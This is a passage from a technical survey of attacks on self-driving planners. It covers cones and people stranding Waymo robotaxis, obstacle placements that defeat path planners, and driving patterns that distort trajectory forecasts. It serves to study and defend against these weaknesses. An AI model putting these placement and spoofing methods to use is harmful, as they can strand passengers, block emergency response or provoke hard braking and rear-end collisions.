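The evidence about Apollo is better because several later tools tested version 7.0. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) started with six driving tasks in which Apollo took the best path. It then added traffic cones and vehicles that left this path free, and checked whether Apollo still took it. In one case, two obstacles near the exit of a junction made the planner treat a 3.5-metre lane as impassable for a car 2.1 metres wide, so it took a worse path from the neighbouring lane.

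This resembles the lane-width flaw but may have a different cause. In Cheng and colleagues' explanatory examples, the best path stays more than 0.5 metres from each obstacle. Two obstacles directly opposite each other would then be at least 3.1 metres apart. Subtracting two margins of 0.4 metres leaves 2.3 metres, still enough for the car. So unless the obstacles were closer together than in those examples, Apollo 7.0 must have used a larger margin or a different rule.

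Excessive caution was common among the failures. In 10% of them, the planner put too much weight on keeping its distance from stationary obstacles, and in 12% it was too cautious about vehicles behind it, as in the lane-change flaw. In another 57%, it misjudged how much obstacles affected the lane or how much room was between them.

Judging whether a path is worse than necessary was difficult. Decictor flagged an average of 63.9 cases in a set of four-hour runs, one for each task, compared with 35.4 for the best alternative. The researchers all agreed that an average of 38.7 of Decictor's cases were clearly worse. Decictor also discards any test in which the car fails to reach its destination, so it finds needless detours but would miss a permanent stop.

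*SafePlanner*, from January 2026, looks for cars that stand still too long, as well as for collisions and missed destinations. In 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0, it recorded 520 failures, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. One cause was a check on whether two lanes are close enough for a lane change. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the check allows their centres to be at most 3.8 metres apart, a margin of 0.3 metres. On the test map the centres were 3.88 metres apart, so the car could not change lanes and eventually stopped.

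Another cause was the way Apollo handles stop signs. Apollo places a virtual wall in front of the car and removes it only while the planner is in stop-sign mode. If the car recalculates its route after its front has crossed the stop line, the planner switches to ordinary lane following, so the wall stays in place and the car stays stopped permanently.

The researchers patched four of the causes themselves, including these two, and saw no side effects in later tests, so some needless stops are easy to repair. But neither of these two repairs required the car to pass closer to an obstacle, so they do not resolve the trade-off over margins. The researchers blame Apollo's path optimisation for several other failures, but warn that changing it could cause failures in situations it now handles well. *SafePlanner* did not retest the nine flaws. Its scenes contain one other vehicle, travelling in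 the same direction as the car, and no objects beside the road. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) is closer to the original attack, since it searches for harmful but realistic placements of roadside objects.

When several self-driving cars meet, caution can stop them even without an attacker. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, in which each car waits for another to go first. The tool draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has stopped and B's predicted path conflicts with the path A was about to take. A closed loop of arrows is a deadlock. In tests of one learned driving system and one built from separate modules, the tool found an average of 188.2 deadlocks, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative. An attacker might be able to start a deadlock by stopping a single car, but the study did not test this.

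*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades a car's behaviour on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, the test car passed it without contact in 84 of 252 runs and stopped in the other 168. In 165 of those, it stopped 5.64 to 8.06 metres back, far enough to be graded ultra-conservative. The grade depends on the stopping distance, so it does not show whether the car had room to pass.

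Each arrangement in that test had the same outcome, stopping or passing, in all three runs. The outcome depended much more on the stopped vehicle's sideways position than on its angle. This consistency makes a car easier to test and repair, but a person who finds a position that stops the car once can also expect it to work again.

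## Robotaxis stopped on purpose by cones and people

In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis with his own car and a few traffic cones. Activists in San Francisco had stopped robotaxis with cones three years earlier, and other people have done it just by standing in the road.

Some of these incidents are plain obstruction, which would stop any driver. In others, a person exploits the car's caution, and the car stays stopped when a human driver would find a way to continue. Incidents in which someone deceives the car with false information are harder to find.

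### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man there who stops robotaxis by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of them, then sets out orange cones and throws eggs at the cars. The cones are meant "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The Corolla comes from a fleet that drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, can lease, which hints at a motive. The police have not identified the man.

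Waymo has counted at least 30 such episodes, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police. The company had to take the cars out of service and clean them, which it says cost about $2,000, though Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* gives the figure as "up to $2,000". It is unclear whether the sum covers the seven reported incidents (about $290 each) or all 30 (about $70 each). Neither figure includes lost fares.

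The Denver district attorney's office did not bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman, Matt Jablow, told the *Denver Post*. Jablow also told *Denverite* that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney on a legal way to stop the man. Officials were still investigating on 3 December, according to Stumpf.

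The Corolla is an obstruction, since no driver can go through a parked car. But the man sometimes drives away and leaves the taxi stranded in the road, as VnExpress reports in *Robotaxi bị chặn đường, ném trứng* (2026). After he leaves, only the cones keep the taxi there. A human driver would get out and move them, so this part of the attack exploits the car's caution.

Tangermann writes that Waymo's software treats cones as marking no-go zones. This fits the police report, but he does not attribute it to Waymo, and later in the same article he gives a different mechanism, that the cones obstruct the cars' cameras. One could also call the cones deceptive, because drivers normally take a cone to mean that someone with authority has closed that part of the road. This is deception if the planner infers anything about who put the cone there. But the planner may simply avoid all cones, in which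 case people are exploiting its caution.

### Cones on the bonnet

The tactic became widely known in July 2023, when the activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video of it. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the expansion of Waymo and its competitor Cruise in San Francisco. Its members checked that nobody was inside the car, then put a cone on its bonnet rather than on the road.

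KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, from August 2023, describes a car that stood still with its side lights flashing orange after activists put a cone on it. The activists expected it to stay there until someone removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times in a few months.

Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered KQED's questions about why a cone disables the car. In a broadcast carried by Wyoming Public Media (2023), the reporter said that the cone confuses the car's sensors and shuts it down. That is a journalist's summary, and at least three mechanisms would fit it:

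- The cone blocks part of a sensor's view, and the car stops because it can no longer see well enough to drive.
- Perception reports an object directly in front of the car. Because the cone travels with the car, no movement increases the distance to it, and the planner never finds a path that it considers free of collisions.
- The software detects that someone has tampered with the car and stops it as a precaution.

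The flashing lights suggest that the car entered a planned safe state rather than breaking down, but all three mechanisms could lead to such a state. If the first mechanism is right, the attack resembles what control engineers call denial of service. The second could involve deception if the perception system places the cone on the road ahead instead of on the car.

The available evidence still favors classifying this as exploitation of caution, because the car stayed where it was even though the road was clear and the cone was harmless. Ziwen Wan, whose team found the needless stops in open-source planners, also pointed to overcautious software when he spoke to KQED. His research did not cover Cruise or Waymo, so it makes this explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

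A human driver with a cone on the bonnet would also stop, then get out and remove it. The robotaxi's decision to stop may therefore be quite reasonable, and its weakness is that it cannot remove the cone.

### People in the road

A video from September 2026 shows a man testing a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Carscoops' *PSA* says he hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of the car, which stopped. He ran alongside it, crossed back onto the street, and later appeared to make two more attempts. The car stopped every time, even in the last attempt, when he did not step onto the street.

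The Cybercab stopped when the man was in its path, as any driver should, so those stops are obstruction. The last stop is closer to deception. If the car stopped because it expected him to step out, he had deliberately caused it to make a false prediction. But a careful human driver who had just watched him jump out would probably have stopped too, and the video does not show what the car predicted.

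The same behaviour is riskier than it looks. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres per second, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Even with no reaction time, it needs

11.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 8.8 metres

to stop. No software can avoid hitting a person who jumps out closer than that, unless the car has room to swerve. Other drivers are at risk too. A Jeep ended up stuck behind the Cybercab and quickly changed lanes to get past.

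Reliable braking may also encourage people to try this. In simple terms, a person gains from stepping in front of a car if

G > p × L

where G is what they get out of it, p is the chance that the car hits them, and L is the harm if it does. With a human driver, p includes the chance that the driver is looking at a phone. A robotaxi that nearly always stops makes p very small, so even a small G, such as a funny video, can be enough.

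Sometimes the passenger suffers. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a car and asked the woman inside for her phone number. NBC Bay Area reports what appears to be the same incident, and another in which a group gathered around a Waymo and sprayed graffiti on it while three visitors from Los Angeles screamed inside. One woman called the company's support line because the car would not move.

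These cases are obstruction, since a human driver could not lawfully drive into the men either. However, a human taxi driver might have reversed, and the men might have hesitated to annoy a person.

### A prank on the dispatch system

In a 2025 prank near Coit Tower in San Francisco, a group reportedly ordered many Waymo cars to the same dead-end street. Hoodline (2025) attributes the prank to a man named Walz and describes it as coordinated. Of all these incidents, this is the strongest candidate for deception. A ride request normally means that someone wants to travel, so if the pranksters did not intend to ride, their requests were false data. The dispatch system has no obvious way to detect that dozens of separate requests are part of one prank.

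The prank misled the system that assigns cars to customers, though, not any car's planner. Each planner correctly drove its car to the destination it received. The cars could still have got in each other's way once they arrived, but that would be a planning problem that didn't involve false information.

A similar jam had already happened without a prank. By August 2023, according to KQED, Safe Street Rebel had recorded a case in which dozens of robotaxis gathered in a residential cul-de-sac and clogged the street. Limiting how many cars the dispatch system sends to one short street would help in both cases.

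### What the companies can do

Waymo's passengers can reach a support agent at any hour. The company says these agents help riders through the situation and coordinate with the police, according to a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

In remote assistance, a worker elsewhere looks at the scene and advises the driving system. Tangermann refers to an earlier report that workers in the Philippines step in when Waymo cars can't handle a situation. Such a worker could see that the cones in Denver were a prank and, if the gaps were wide enough, suggest a path between them. But a remote worker can't remove a cone from a car's bonnet or make it safe to drive at a person. To end those stops, someone has to come to the car or the person blocking it has to leave.

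Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have announced a software change aimed at people who stop cars on purpose. Waymo does make fleet-wide changes after other failures. It recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted service in severe weather after several incidents in floodwater (SFist, 2026).

Changing how the cars respond to cones would be harder to get right, because the obvious fix is to make them more willing to drive past cones. In Denver, Waymo's cars have gone past barriers at farmers' markets and nearly driven onto a freshly paved road, according to VnExpress. A looser rule would probably make such mistakes more common. Carscoops reported in August 2026 that a Tesla robotaxi, boxed in by bollards, "bulldozed its way out". Few people would want robotaxis to do that routinely when the obstacle might be a road crew's barrier.

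The car could be required to get a remote worker's approval before passing any cone that has appeared since the car stopped. It would still follow its strict rule for ordinary roadworks. This would cause little delay overall if such stops are rare, but a group that stopped many cars at once could leave them all waiting for the same few workers.

### Police and prosecutors

San Francisco prosecutors have charged people who attacked Waymo cars with damaging them. In August 2025, they charged Walker Reed Quinn with three counts of vandalism causing over $400 in damage and one count causing under $400 with prior convictions, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Hoodline reports that the incidents began with traffic cones placed on the cars' sensors and escalated to stamping through windscreens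 with passengers inside.

In another case, the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for incidents over three days in June 2024, each involving more than $400 in damage. The cars' cameras recorded every incident. He pleaded not guilty.

The Denver police also have good evidence: they have photographs and video of the man, and they know which company leases out his car. But the city's prosecutors object that eggs which wash off cause no damage at all. Waymo's cleaning costs come to less than $400 per incident on either reading, but the amount may not be the obstacle, since San Francisco's prosecutors also brought a charge for damage below that sum. A vandalism law seems even less likely to apply to a person who stops a robotaxi and leaves it clean, although other laws, such as those on blocking traffic, might.

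Some lawmakers are holding the companies responsible. California now lets police issue citations to the operators of autonomous vehicles, and Los Angeles officials reportedly support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic, according to SFist. These measures respond to a real problem. In 2023, San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations, and Austin's leaders have said that Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. But unless the rules make an exception for stops that other people cause on purpose, a person who traps a robotaxi could also get its operator fined, which would give someone with a grudge against the company another reason to do it.

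### How often it happens

Nobody outside the companies knows how often people stop robotaxis on purpose. The published counts mostly measure other things. For example, 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* gives a total for attacks of every kind, and the Waymo data that Westword cites cover collisions.

| Place and period | Count | What the count includes |
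|---|---|---|
| Arizona, from 2017 | At least 21 | Attacks on Waymo vehicles, including slashed tyres |
| San Francisco, a few months of 2023 | Dozens | Cones that one group put on robotaxis |
| San Francisco, six months of 2023 | 55 | Self-driving cars in the way of rescue operations |
| San Francisco, three days in June 2024 | 17 | Alleged vandalism by one man |
| Denver, from September 2026 | At least 30 | Waymo cars stopped or egged by one man |
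| All Waymo's driverless service, from 2020 | Over 1,600 | Collisions that led to police reports |

When Waymo was providing 100,000 trips a week, it called incidents in which people stop or attack an occupied car "exceedingly rare" but did not say how many there were. A spokesperson could reasonably use that phrase for one incident a week (one in 100,000 trips) or for ten (one in 10,000).

Regulators could collect the missing figures, but an Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near-misses failed to advance, according to SFist. The bill might not have covered a car stopped behind a cone anyway, since no collision nearly occurs.

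Police records are a poor substitute. In Denver they cover only seven of at least 30 incidents. The woman whom the two men trapped in San Francisco filed no report because she doubted that the police would do anything. News coverage over-represents successful attempts, since a stranded robotaxi makes a better video than one that drives round a cone. It is therefore impossible to say how often such attempts fail.

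The Denver count is the most useful one for estimating frequency. There were thirty incidents between the launch on 1 September and the first reports on 24 November, or about 2.5 a week. One man seems to have caused all of them, so past rates are a poor guide to future ones. The known rate would fall to zero if he stopped, and could double within days if a few people copied him.

The evidence that robotaxis are easy to stop is much stronger. A cone, a borrowed lane position or a few steps into the road was enough to stop a commercial robotaxi, and none of the people involved needed access to its software. The Denver man has done it many times, so his success does not depend on luck.

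The incidents offer little evidence of why the software stopped the car. Companies hold most of the records and don't always share them. In 2018, after a man in a PT Cruiser had harassed Waymo's test cars in Chandler, Arizona, the company showed the police a video but would not release it to them, according to Phoenix New Times. Even a video shows only what the car did, so to tell a blocked sensor from an overcautious planner, an investigator would need the car's internal log, including the objects the perception system reported and the rule that triggered the stop.

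## Obstacles that make the planning problem harder to solve

A planner with accurate information and sound decision rules still has to find a path in time. An attacker can put an obstacle where it makes the best path much longer or any path harder to compute. Researchers have tested such attacks mostly on mazes, drones and indoor robots, so it is less clear how well they would work on cars.

### One blocked cell

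A search-based planner represents the world as a set of positions joined by moves and searches for the sequence of moves to the goal with the lowest total weight. The grid below shows two streets separated by a canal. S is the start, G is the goal, # is water, and the two gaps in the water are bridges.

```
. S . . . . .
# . # # # # .
. G . . . . .
```

The car can move one cell up, down, left or right. A\*, a standard search algorithm, gives each cell a score:

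f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps taken to reach the cell, and h is an optimistic estimate of the steps left that ignores the water. The algorithm examines the cell with the lowest score next. The start scores 0 + 2 and the near bridge 1 + 1, so the search goes straight across and finds a two-step path after examining three cells.

If someone blocks the near bridge, the shortest path runs five cells right, two down and five left. It takes 12 steps, six times as many as before. The search examines 14 cells, almost five times as many as before, because the low estimates near the start are now misleading.

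The attacker has to pick the right cell, because only one of the 14 free cells, not counting the start and the goal, has any effect when blocked alone. Once the near bridge is closed, however, blocking any of 11 other cells removes every path.

### Mazes and planning competitions

Vie and colleagues studied how to find such weak points automatically. Their attacker deletes actions, the individual moves available to the planner. The obvious method is to delete each action in the current plan in turn and rerun the planner each time. Deleting any other action leaves the current plan intact, so a plan with p actions needs only p + 1 runs. For k deletions, the number of runs grows roughly as pᵏ, which soon becomes impractical.

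As a shortcut, they generated 500 random mazes of 15 × 15 cells, found the most harmful extra wall in each, and stored the pattern of the 3 × 3 cells around it. During an attack, the program adds a wall when the cells just ahead of the moving agent match a stored pattern.

The agent in the mazes used D\* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that repairs its path when the map changes. An attacker who knew the agent's next move and how it estimated distances made the path longer or left the agent without one in 66.9% of cases by adding one wall, and in 82.7% by adding two. An attacker who knew neither did almost as well, with 60.4% and 82.8%, although another passage in the paper gives 56.5% and 79.0%. Keeping the planner's design secret would therefore have protected it very little.

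The detours were short. The better-informed attacker added an average of 2.5 steps with one wall and 4.6 with two. Without diagonal moves, every detour adds an even number of steps, so the shortest possible detour adds 2.

Vie and colleagues also attacked Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner, on seven groups of problems, which included competition puzzles and ground traffic at Munich airport. In six of the groups, up to four deletions worsened the plan or removed every solution in at least 70% of the problems. All the airport problems became unsolvable after two deletions. Problems that split into independent tasks held up better, because a deletion usually affected only one task. A few deletions improved the plan, because Fast Downward does not guarantee the best plan and a deletion sometimes led it to a better one.

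Vie and colleagues prove that finding the most harmful set of k deletions is NP-hard. They start from the problem of choosing which k roads to close to make the shortest route between two places as long as possible, which is already known to be NP-hard. They turn each junction into a state and each road into an action with the same cost. A fast method for finding the most harmful deletions would then also solve the road problem.

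This result gives a car little protection. The problem is hard when k is large, but an attacker with one or two obstacles and a street map can try every position. The attacker also does not need to find the worst possible obstacle if a fairly bad one is enough.

### Planning by reducing a cost

Many planners do not search a grid. They start with a rough trajectory and improve it repeatedly. If x is the trajectory and a is the position of the obstacles, the planner tries to minimise

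cost(x, a) = w₁ × (how jerky x is) + w₂ × (how close x comes to the obstacles a)

In the simplest version, each iteration moves *x* a short way in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. An attacker who moves an obstacle changes *a*, and therefore the function the planner is minimising.

A cost function is much harder to minimise if, near its minimum, it curves steeply in one direction and gently in another, like a long, narrow valley. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest is the condition number, κ. With a step size short enough for the steep direction, each iteration multiplies the error in the gentle direction by 1 − 1/κ. Removing 99% of that error takes 44 iterations if κ is 10 and about 4,600 if κ is 1,000. Methods that estimate the curvature as they go are less affected.

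An obstacle exactly in the middle of the path can also leave the planner without a useful direction. The reasons to go left and right cancel out, so the planner may stay on a path that hits the obstacle.

Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, tested both effects in simulation. A target drone had to cross a map full of obstacles while an attacking drone, no faster than the target, kept moving to awkward positions. The attacker knew the map and the target's position but had no access to the target's planner. It inferred from the target's turns what the planner was trying to avoid, then moved to the opposite side. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the target reached its goal. The cautious settings put more weight on avoiding collisions.

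| Planner and optimiser | Settings | No attacker | With attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | Cautious | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Cautious | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Cautious | 100% | 44% |

In nearly all the failures, the target hit a fixed obstacle on the map rather than the attacking drone. When that drone instead flew in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal in 90% of trials, so the attacker's choice of positions caused most of the failures.

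The attack also slowed the planners down. In one sample trial, Loco exceeded its attack-free maximum number of iterations in 40% of its replanning steps, and Fast did so in 30%. On a map with few obstacles, the planners again needed more iterations but collisions were rare, so the attack depended on clutter already on the map.

### Recent attacks on robots

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a single obstacle to delay a robot. The attack program tests every position along the robot's A\* path and picks the one that forces the longest detour. In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the obstacle delayed the robot by an average of 36%, or about 18 seconds.

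A four-legged robot then ran three small courses. The delay was 86% in a tunnel, 10% at a T-shaped wall and 1.75% at a turn. The delay at the turn was only 0.23 seconds, averaged over three runs, so it may just be ordinary variation. The algorithm was the same each time, so the large differences came from the layout.

The obstacle in these tests was false data that malicious software added to the robot's internal map. A real box in the same place should lengthen the path in the same way, but the attacker would have to carry it there before the robot passed. Even the software sometimes added the obstacle too late or in a poor position, and the attack failed in 8.7% of the simulated runs.

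Changes to the physical scene can make planners fail. *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandão, 2024) examines this kind of attack. Szvoren and colleagues report that small changes to the surroundings raised planners' failure rates to as much as 95%.

That attack has to run the victim's planner repeatedly. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Occluding the Solution Space*. They sampled 15,000 poses of a robot arm and recorded which parts of the surrounding space the arm occupied most often. Their program then places 5-centimetre boxes to cover as much of that space as possible, keeping them at least 10 centimetres from the arm's start and goal. The preparation takes about 21 minutes for each type of arm, and each attack after that takes just over a second.

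The tests covered three planners in three simulated scenes, with a limit of five seconds per plan. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine combinations.

| Boxes | Chosen positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62–83% | 75–98% |
| 3 | 22–65% | 75–99% |
| 5 | 0% | 73–99% |

When boxes were placed at random, it took between 39 and 93 to stop the planners completely. On a real robot arm, the planner could still find a narrow path past one box, but with three or five it consistently timed out and aborted safely. Tang and colleagues do not say how many times they ran the physical tests.

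The five-box scenes are described as completely blocked, but the experiment does not prove this. The tested planners search by random sampling, so a planner that found no path in five seconds might have found one in a longer search.

The boxes also disrupted two learned models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. With three boxes, the success rate fell to 0% for OpenVLA and 14% for π0.5. These models failed less safely than the ordinary planners, which reported that they had no path. The learned models slowed down near a box, drifted into it and then got stuck or moved back and forth. An end-to-end planner in a car might have a similar weakness, which is a reason to keep a separate check on its output.

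### What applies to cars

A car has much less time to plan than a robot arm on a table. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 69 metres in five seconds. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) describes an Autoware benchmark in which lidar data arrives ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to turn a scan into an estimate of possible collisions. The standard software met this deadline, and better scheduling cut the worst-case time to under 25 milliseconds.

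Crowded scenes use up some of this time. *COLA* (2023) found that Apollo's localisation module took longer when it had more obstacles to process. Speed can also matter more than precision. In a 2021 simulation with perfect perception, *Pylot* found that a fast, coarse version of a planner did better in an emergency swerve than a slow, fine one.

The closest evidence for cars comes from a test without an attacker. In *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Emam and Gerdts (2025) simulated a car that had to steer between two stationary obstacles, deliberately placed to make planning difficult. A path existed, but a standard optimising planner failed to find it within 30 iterations, a limit that stood in for a time limit. The same planner succeeded on a second course with plenty of room. Two badly placed objects can therefore keep a car's planner from finding a path in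 time, even when they don't block the road.

Other parts of the robot experiments apply less well to cars. A car on a road usually has only a few options, such as passing on the left, passing on the right or waiting. Some planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, so an attacker cannot make them iterate for longer. Vemprala and Kapoor suggest this kind of planner as a defence. Their drones crashed because they followed bad trajectories, but the validation steps in Autoware and Waymo's software should reject a path that runs into a known obstacle.

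If the objects leave no path, the attack is plain obstruction. The attacks that matter most for planner design leave a path that the planner cannot find in time.

Route planning is closer to the maze experiments. One closed street causes little delay in a dense street grid but a lot at a bridge or tunnel. The attacker may not need a barrier. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who created a false traffic jam by carrying 99 phones along an empty street, and mapping software routed drivers around it. The attacker in their paper has to know the destination, though, and a stranger in the street seldom knows where a robotaxi is going.

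Vie and colleagues see no easy defence for route planners. Always taking the shortest route makes a planner predictable, but taking a longer route to be unpredictable causes some of the harm the attacker intended. They suggest hiding the destination and planning how to recover from a blocked route.

### Time limits and fallback plans

A car can protect itself from a slow computation by setting a time limit and keeping a backup plan ready. Emam and Gerdts compared several ways to do this on the course with two obstacles. When the car reused part of its previous plan, it got stuck at the narrowest point.

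Two methods worked. One first plans for an empty road, then adds the obstacles gradually over 20 stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. If time runs out, the car can use the latest trajectory that passes a safety check. With this method, the car drove smoothly and planning took 24 milliseconds on average.

The other method computes a stopping trajectory in parallel. Each time the car braked, its lower speed made the planning problem easier, until the main planner recovered. This version took 45 milliseconds on average. However, the published times are averages, and an attacker would look for the obstacle positions that take longest to plan around.

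*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the car acts on an optimistic plan only if it has already found a safe fallback for the next moment. Otherwise it follows the fallback it stored one step earlier. An attacker who slows down the current computation cannot take away that stored fallback. The car can also switch early if it predicts that a computation will miss its deadline. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites methods that predict this by comparing the computation's progress with intermediate targets.

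The stored fallback is safe only if the car has allowed for everything other road users might do, but in practice the method assumes they obey traffic rules. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that when others break the assumed rules, the emergency manoeuvre itself might cause a collision. Allowing for every violation makes the car excessively cautious, as in worst-case planning, which roboticists call the "frozen robot problem".

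Stopping the car defeats an attacker who wants it to hit an obstacle, but helps one who wants to block a street or cause a rear-end collision. The goal of a fallback is usually a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped safely on the hard shoulder. This is better than stopping in a traffic lane, but it still strands the passenger.

The effect of the attack depends largely on what the car does next. Braking from 50 kilometres an hour at 3 metres per second squared takes 4.6 seconds, enough for 46 new planning attempts at ten a second. Once the car has stopped, it can search for a path for several seconds, as the robot arm did. If the objects leave a gap, the car should usually find it and drive on, so the attack causes only a short delay. Stopping to search may not work against an obstacle that keeps moving, like the second drone. If there is no gap, more computing time will not help,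 and the car needs another route or help from a person.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set out a recovery sequence for robots in general. The robot stops, backs up to the last position from which it had a safe option, plans again with more candidate actions over a shorter period, and finally asks a person for help. They want developers to report how often a robot reaches each stage alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful. For a car under attack, the length of each stop also matters. Ten three-second stops delay the car by half a minute, but a single stop without a recovery plan can block the street until someone arrives.

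## Misleading the forecast of where other vehicles will go

A planner has to forecast where other vehicles will be in a few seconds and leave room for them. An attacker who distorts this forecast can make a car brake or swerve for a movement that never happens, or fail to react to one that does. Researchers first distorted forecasts by slightly altering another vehicle's past path in recorded traffic, and later by placing a few pieces of cardboard beside a parked car.

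### From past positions to a future path

Researchers using the nuScenes dataset usually give a trajectory prediction model four past positions for each vehicle and have it predict the next twelve, all half a second apart. Developers train the model on recorded traffic until its forecasts are close to what the vehicles did next. Many models also use the road map, each vehicle's heading and speed, and the movements of nearby vehicles. Some predict a single path, while others predict several and assign each a probability.

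The planner compares these paths with the car's own planned path. If a forecast path crosses it at about the time the car would be there, the planner slows the car to let the other vehicle pass, or steers around it. The planner can't wait until a vehicle has cut in, because by then there may be no room to stop.

The simplest forecast assumes that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, and it shows how a small error grows. Suppose perception places a vehicle correctly until the latest moment, then reports it δ metres too far to the left. If the positions are Δt seconds apart, the vehicle appears to be moving left at δ/Δt metres per second, and the forecast for T seconds ahead is wrong by

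δ + (δ/Δt) × T

If positions are measured half a second apart and only the latest is wrong, by 0.3 metres sideways, a three-second forecast that assumes constant velocity will be wrong by 2.1 metres. Half the width of a 3.7-metre lane is 1.85 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane appears to be heading into the next one. If every position had the same 0.3-metre error, the car would appear to have no sideways speed, and the forecast would be wrong by only 0.3 metres.

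### When a forecast error matters

Researchers usually measure forecasts by two errors. If p is the forecast position at each of T future steps and s is the true one, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖pₜ − sₜ‖ and FDE = ‖p_T − s_T‖

The ADE is the average distance between the forecast and actual positions, and the FDE is the distance at the last step. Neither depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a parked car stands 3.5 metres to the right of the line a self-driving car will follow, and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. The table compares two false forecasts, one in which the parked car moves away from the road at 2 metres per second and one in which it pulls out at 1 metre per second.

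| False forecast | Error after 1, 2 and 3 s | ADE | FDE | Distance from the self-driving car's line after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away | 2, 4 and 6 m | 4 m | 6 m | 9.5 m |
| Pulls out | 1, 2 and 3 m | 2 m | 3 m | 0.5 m |

The first forecast has twice the error of the second, but the planner doesn't need to respond to it. In the second, the parked car enters the self-driving car's path after 1.7 seconds, so the self-driving car has to brake if it would be passing at that time. The miss rate, which Hagenus and colleagues define as the share of forecasts whose final error exceeds a set limit, also doesn't account for the direction of the error. A large increase in any of these measures therefore doesn't show that an attack is dangerous.

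### Driving along a misleading path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) published the first attack on these models in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. The attacker drives near the victim along a path that differs from an ordinary one by at most a metre. The deviations are chosen by a search to maximise the forecast's error, while keeping speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in recorded traffic.

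Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the attack raised the ADE by an average of 167% and the FDE by 150%. The researchers also measured errors in particular directions, such as to the left or forwards, and assumed that an error of half a lane width (1.85 metres) would probably change the victim's decision. By this standard, 62.2% of the attacks succeeded. However, the count appears to include lengthwise errors, and an error of 1.85 metres is a weaker sign of danger in that direction because it is less than half the length of a car.

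Much smaller deviations, limited to 0.2 metres, still raised the ADE on one dataset by 86%. Keeping successive forecasts wrong was harder, because each past position contributes to several of them, and a deviation that spoils one may not spoil the next. On the same dataset, the average sideways error was 2.49 metres when the attacker targeted a single forecast but 0.95 metres when the attack had to last three seconds.

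Accuracy in normal traffic was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. On that dataset, a model called Trajectron++ had an ADE of 1.31 metres without an attack, compared with 2.37 for a simpler model, FQA. Under attack, Trajectron++ had the larger error, at 7.11 metres compared with 5.64 for FQA. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect on it. Adding a map lowered the error of Trajectron++ under attack on nuScenes from 8.73 to 6.81 metres, since an attacker cannot change the map by driving.

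In one scene, Zhang and colleagues examined how the forecasting error would affect the planner. A car drove straight ahead in the lane beside the victim, never more than half a metre from its original path. The average leftward error in the forecast of the car's path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the car appeared to be changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo, the victim would then brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than ordinary tyres usually allow on a dry road. A driver close behind would have little chance of stopping in time. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

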